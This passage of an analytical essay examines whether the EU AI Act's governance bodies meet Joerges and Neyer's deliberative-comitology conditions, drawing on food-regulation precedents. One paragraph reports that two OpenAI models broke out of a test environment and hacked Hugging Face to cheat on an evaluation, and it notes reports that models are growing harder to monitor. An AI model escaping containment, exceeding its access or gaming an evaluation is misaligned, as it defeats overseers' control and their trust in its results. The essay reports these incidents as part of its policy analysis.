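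Motives are even harder to infer from official statistics. The European Commission (2024) lists meetings, written votes, opinions, adopted measures and cases that went to the appeal committee. Committees rarely reject a draft, but Brandsma and Blom-Hansen explain that this proves little because the states may agree with the Commission, be unable to unite against it, or have struck a deal that the Commission then put into its draft. The minutes seldom help, since most record only that a topic was discussed.

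Critics also cite the committees' workload as evidence against the theory. In 2004 the committees delivered 2,777 opinions, too many to debate them all in depth. Joerges called this "both true and inconclusive", because his claim concerned long-term cooperation on mostly uncontroversial matters. The roughly 250 committees averaged about eleven opinions each, which leaves time for real discussion of a few. But the volume does mean that most comitology is routine, and a theory about how officials argue explains little about drafts that nobody discusses.

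### Deadlock over modified maize and glyphosate

On some subjects the committees fail to reach agreement through either deliberation or bargaining. The lawyer Kieran Bradley studied a company's application in the 1990s to sell genetically modified maize in the EU. As Brandsma and Blom-Hansen recount, the committee of national officials blocked the Commission's proposal, and the matter went to the Council. The ministers were too divided to decide by the deadline, and the Commission adopted its own proposal.

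The weedkiller glyphosate caused similar trouble under the present rules. In 2023 neither the committee nor the appeal committee reached a qualified majority for or against renewing its approval, and the Commission renewed it for ten years. Such cases count against Pollack's account as well as Joerges and Neyer's, because the states neither agreed on a reason nor controlled the Commission, their agent. A government that expects opposition at home can abstain, let the Commission decide and then blame it.

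An earlier vote on glyphosate shows the risk of inferring motives from voting results. In November 2017 the appeal committee approved a five-year renewal because Germany, which had abstained before, voted in favour. The German agriculture minister had ordered the change against the wishes of the environment minister, and Chancellor Angela Merkel criticised him for breaking the government's own rules. Someone who saw only the voting record might wrongly conclude that the other states had persuaded Germany.

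### Where the two sides really disagree

Both sides can accept that interests shape what governments say in committees, but they disagree about whether arguments ever change a vote that interests alone would not have changed. To find out, a researcher would need to know each state's position before and after a discussion, and what the state gave up by changing it. The Commission has tried to keep such positions confidential. In January 2025 the European Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in a case brought by Pollinis, a French environmental group that wanted documents showing what individual states had said in a committee about the risks of pesticides to bees.

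This kind of access also matters to the democratic critics, because people can hardly contest a government's position without knowing what it was. Joerges believes that experts, campaigners and national publics can do much of the contesting from outside. Schmalz-Bruns wants citizens to take part in the decision itself, so more transparency would not satisfy him.

Studies of committees cannot settle whether good reasoning is an acceptable substitute for the consent that voters give in elections. Joerges's best argument is still that national elections exclude foreigners, so a committee in which a foreign producer's government can demand reasons is better than having no say. But the consumers in every member state who will bear the risk also need someone to speak for them, and they may disagree with the official who does.

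## Do the AI Act's committees meet the theory's conditions?

No published study appears to apply Joerges and Neyer's theory to the AI Act, so the comparison below is original. It starts with the food committees that Joerges and Neyer studied, because three of the AI Act's bodies have close counterparts among them.

| AI Act body | Counterpart in the food sector | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act committee | Standing Committee on Foodstuffs | Works under one law instead of about 35 |
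| Scientific panel | Scientific Committee for Food | Can warn the AI Office without a request |
| Advisory forum | Advisory Committee on Foodstuffs | Advises on applying the law, not only on new legislation |
| AI Board | None | Coordinates national authorities |

Article 98 of the AI Act creates a committee that the Commission must involve in implementing acts. This committee is separate from the AI Board, which looks like a second Standing Committee because national officials sit on it. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the Board as the body that the Commission must involve. Because the two bodies are separate, a good discussion in the Board does not prove that governments debated a measure before they voted on it.

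The AI Act's bodies are also much younger. Joerges and Neyer thought that delegates came to see problems in similar ways after knowing each other for a long time, and the Standing Committee had existed for 28 years when they published their article. The AI Act committee dates from 2024, and the panel and the forum only started work in June 2026.

### Do states reason together?

The rules for the scientific panel offer the best chance so far to follow a draft through the AI Act committee. The Commission published the draft on 18 October 2024 and took public comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The annual statistics in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) show that the committee met once in 2024 and delivered no opinions. The Commission adopted the rules on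 7 March 2025 with the committee's approval, so the member states must have voted between January and early March.

At least one important provision changed between the draft and the final rules. The draft apparently required a qualified majority of the panel to issue an alert, judging by the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned of deadlock and called the bar unnecessarily high, because an alert does not automatically lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk. The final rules require only a simple majority.

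The institute gave a reason and the text then changed in that direction, which is roughly what deliberation should look like from outside. But the states may have asked for the change without reading the institute's comments, or the Commission may have reconsidered on its own. The published regulation doesn't include a vote count or any state's position. Even a full voting record would not settle the question, as Germany's 2017 vote on glyphosate showed.

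The wider statistics are also hard to interpret. In 2024 the committees run by the Commission's digital department, which also runs the AI Act committee, delivered 43 opinions, all of them positive. This is not clear evidence of strong consensus, because 22 of the opinions came from the Digital Services Committee, which uses the advisory procedure. The Commission can override member states under that procedure, so they had less reason to oppose its drafts. Committees elsewhere in the system do sometimes withhold approval. In the same year, the committee for the European Solidarity Corps, a youth volunteering programme, rejected a draft, and two agricultural committees each failed once to reach a qualified majority for or against a draft.

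The AI Board provides a little more evidence. At its meeting on 18 November 2026, member states described how they were applying the Act, including their work on regulatory sandboxes and banned AI practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Joerges and Neyer would welcome this, because officials who explain their national practice to colleagues can expect questions about it. However, the Commission's summary mentions no such questions, disagreements or votes.

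At the same meeting, the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect its chair for two years. Ireland chaired the meeting because it held the presidency of the Council, which passes to another country every six months. A chair who stays for two years has time to learn the subject and win the other delegates' trust, and a candidate has to appeal to more than one government. The change makes deliberation easier, but states can also trade favours over who gets the post. The new rules will first apply at the meeting expected in March 2027.

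The draft regulation on model evaluations and fines is a harder test for the AI Act committee. Digital Watch reports that, under the draft, a Commission decision requesting access to a model would have to specify the technical means, the components and the conditions of access. Member states have uneven stakes in these rules, because France is home to the model developer Mistral while most others have no comparable company to protect. Such differences should produce bargaining if Krapohl and Zurek are right about BSE. On Joerges and Neyer's theory, a government that wants to limit access will instead need an argument that also makes sense to states without a developer, such as the risk that secret model files could leak.

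### Who controls the agenda and the experts?

The European Commission opposed letting the food scientists give opinions without being asked, which left it in control of the most persuasive kind of evidence. It has now recruited all 60 experts for the AI Act's scientific panel. Unlike the food scientists, these experts can act without a request, by issuing alerts under the Act.

The panel's first known contribution to enforcement came after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' control. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That autumn, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the panel supplied some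 of the questions.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

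Outside scientists therefore influenced what the regulator asked before it had reached a conclusion. This goes further than the *Angelopharm* judgment, which only required the Commission to hear scientists before it restricted a substance. But the Office decided to send the requests and made the final decision on their wording. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel or whether the Office rejected any.

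The Commission has other ways to steer the panel. Under the 2025 rules, the panel can adopt its own rules of procedure only if its secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run that secretariat. The Commission can also dismiss experts who breach the independence or confidentiality requirements. At the November meeting, the Office presented the priorities on which it wanted scientific help and invited members to suggest further topics "for discussion with the AI Office". In its everyday work, the panel is about as dependent on the Commission as the food scientists were. It is more independent when most of its members want to issue an alert, but the Commission's account of the meeting mentions no alert.

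The panel could also help with what Joerges and Neyer called the "silencing" of states without large industries. A national authority that lacks experts can ask for the panel's support, and the AI Office must take into account all member states' need for effective access to the panel. If the Office refuses a request, it must give the authority its reasons. This is an improvement on the food sector. But a small country still needs the Office's approval, and Novelli and colleagues point out that it may have to pay for the advice.

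Both Majone and his critics wanted to keep industrial policy out of product regulation, but the AI Board mixed the two at its November meeting. The meeting opened with remarks on the EU's AI Innovation Month, and the Commission's envoy for industrial AI explained how he hoped to spread the technology across industries. The Commission also made European competitiveness part of the AI Office's mission when it set up the office. An official who has to both promote and restrain European AI may find some safety arguments inconvenient, even if nobody at the meeting is protecting a particular national company.

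### Can outsiders see and contest decisions?

The advisory forum gives companies and consumers a formal role in implementation, which they lacked in the food sector. On 16 November 2026 its members adopted rules of procedure and elected as co-chairs Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who works for the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and Catarina Santos Nunes, who works for the Portuguese AI company Starkdata.

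Neyer's standard also requires that members be able to challenge the agenda. At the same meeting, the AI Office presented possible topics for advice, and members chose to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. They also discussed the forum's future work, so they had some opportunity to propose other subjects. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the discussion groups presented conclusions but does not give them, so readers cannot later check whether the Office followed the advice.

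Novelli and colleagues propose merging the forum with the scientific panel. They see little reason for two advisory bodies with overlapping tasks, and think a joint body would bring technical and social questions into the same discussion. Joerges and Neyer's theory gives a reason to keep them separate. The panel excludes people whose work for AI providers could affect their independence, whereas the forum exists partly to represent companies, and Novelli and colleagues describe it as close to institutionalised lobbying. If the two merged, the public would find it harder to tell a scientific finding from a commercial position. Novelli and colleagues' second-best option, separate bodies with a joint annual report, would avoid this problem. The panel's chair made a modest start on coordination in November 2026 by speaking to both the Board and the forum.

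Outsiders can see a good deal of the panel's work. The Commission must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, as well as the panel's opinions and recommendations. If the panel holds a hearing, the list of participants and the conclusions must also be public. However, the Commission can withhold an opinion to protect trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union", and the second exception is broad.

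The rules do not list alerts among the documents to be published. The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish them without naming the model or its provider, along with a summary of how the AI Office responded. The final text contains neither requirement, so the panel could warn of a serious risk and the Office could close the case without the public finding out. One argument for some secrecy is that an alert might describe a weakness that criminals could exploit. Another is that so few companies build the most powerful models that readers might guess which one an anonymous alert concerned. These arguments can justify delaying publication or redacting the text, but hardly keeping the number of alerts and their outcomes secret.

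Similar doubts apply to the AI Office. Novelli and colleagues worry that its place inside the Commission will hide its influence on decisions. The EU's rules on access to documents let institutions refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests, and much of what the Office knows comes from companies. Novelli and colleagues want the Commission to document the Office's contributions, including in the comitology register, and to interpret the exceptions to access narrowly.

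The Commission consulted the public on the draft rules for the panel, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who follow the Act's implementation also report to Parliament's committees in recorded sessions, which Parliament lists online. Neyer's later account requires that the people affected by a decision have a "real chance to block" it. These consultations and sessions can expose a weak argument, but they do not give people that chance.

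Companies are in a stronger position than consumer groups to challenge the Commission. If the Commission classifies a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk, Article 52 gives the provider a procedure for contesting this, and the dispute could end up before the Court of Justice. Novelli and colleagues argue that this right checks the Commission's power but also lets wealthy providers delay the stricter rules. A consumer group that thinks the Commission should have classified a model this way has no equivalent procedure.

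### Value judgements outside the committees

Some critics of technocracy look beyond these bodies to the technical standards that companies can follow to show that their high-risk systems comply with the Act. Suppose a standard limits how much a recruitment system's error rates can differ between men and women. Statisticians can measure the difference, but deciding how much is acceptable is a value judgement, like deciding how much risk to accept from a food additive. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* attributes this difficulty to the Act's use of product safety methods to protect fundamental rights. EU law treats such standards as technical documents that involve no political judgement, yet the private bodies that write them now have to address discrimination and privacy.

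A related criticism is that the Act makes providers of general-purpose models assess and reduce the systemic risks of their own models, so a company makes the first judgement about how much danger to the public is tolerable. A contributor to the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law argues that such choices can be political and asks which of them only the EU's legislature should make. Joerges and Neyer objected to leaving such decisions to scientists, and their objection is stronger against a company that profits from the model.

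Defenders of the system can reply that legislators cannot write a new law for every test or model. EU law also counts these standards as legal acts, which gives courts a basis for reviewing them. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can propose common specifications, on which the AI Act committee votes. *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* argues that standards, codes and sandboxes are not inherently democratic, but that each can become more so if its designers provide for participation, open discussion and accountability.

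This reply works best for details that the legislature has left open within clear limits. It is weaker when the limits are vague, as they are for an "acceptable" systemic risk. Even perfect deliberation in a committee would then improve only the part of the decision that reached the committee.

### Does the AI Office bypass the states?

For general-purpose models, member states help to write the procedures, but the Commission decides individual cases. No committee votes on whether to question OpenAI or fine a provider. If an alert leads the AI Office to act, the Office must first inform the AI Board but does not need its agreement. The Digital Omnibus extended the Commission's authority by giving the Office sole charge of many AI systems that national authorities would otherwise have supervised.

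This appears to leave little room for a theory based on states giving each other reasons. For general-purpose models, states also lack the safeguard clauses that Joerges valued. The Act provides a close equivalent only for AI systems. Under Articles 79 and 81, a national authority can restrict a dangerous system if its operator fails to fix it, and has to justify the restriction if another state or the Commission objects.

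However, the states agreed to the Omnibus themselves, as the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) of 29 June records. Central enforcement also prevents a government from protecting a domestic company at its neighbours' expense, which is the problem Joerges and Neyer started from.

Under EU data protection law, the Irish authority supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, and its decisions have been contentious. The European Data Protection Board can overrule a national authority in disputes over such decisions, but Novelli and colleagues point out that the AI Board cannot. They fear that a government could then interpret the limits on facial recognition loosely and use it to watch protesters. The AI Act therefore relies on persuasion for most high-risk systems and on central power for general-purpose models. Joerges and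 Neyer wanted something between the two, in which states could differ but would be legally obliged to justify doing so.

Novelli and colleagues suggest turning the AI Office into a separate agency with its own legal identity, like the European Food Safety Authority. This change, which resembles Majone's solution, would give the Office more distance from the Commission's political aims, including its industrial policy. However, they warn that an agency might become isolated or drift from the EU's wider objectives.

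The AI Office needs enough people to check what companies tell it. Stan reported that its evaluation unit, which is only one part of the Office, had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. That unit has to deal with some of the richest companies in the world. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff and money, but Novelli and colleagues found no similar requirement for the Office.

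In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations and their supporters told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as those about computing power or safety test results. The food study showed that control of the evidence matters for deliberation as well as enforcement, and AI providers hold most of the evidence about their systems. If the Office cannot check it, the states and the panel will base their debates on facts selected by the companies.
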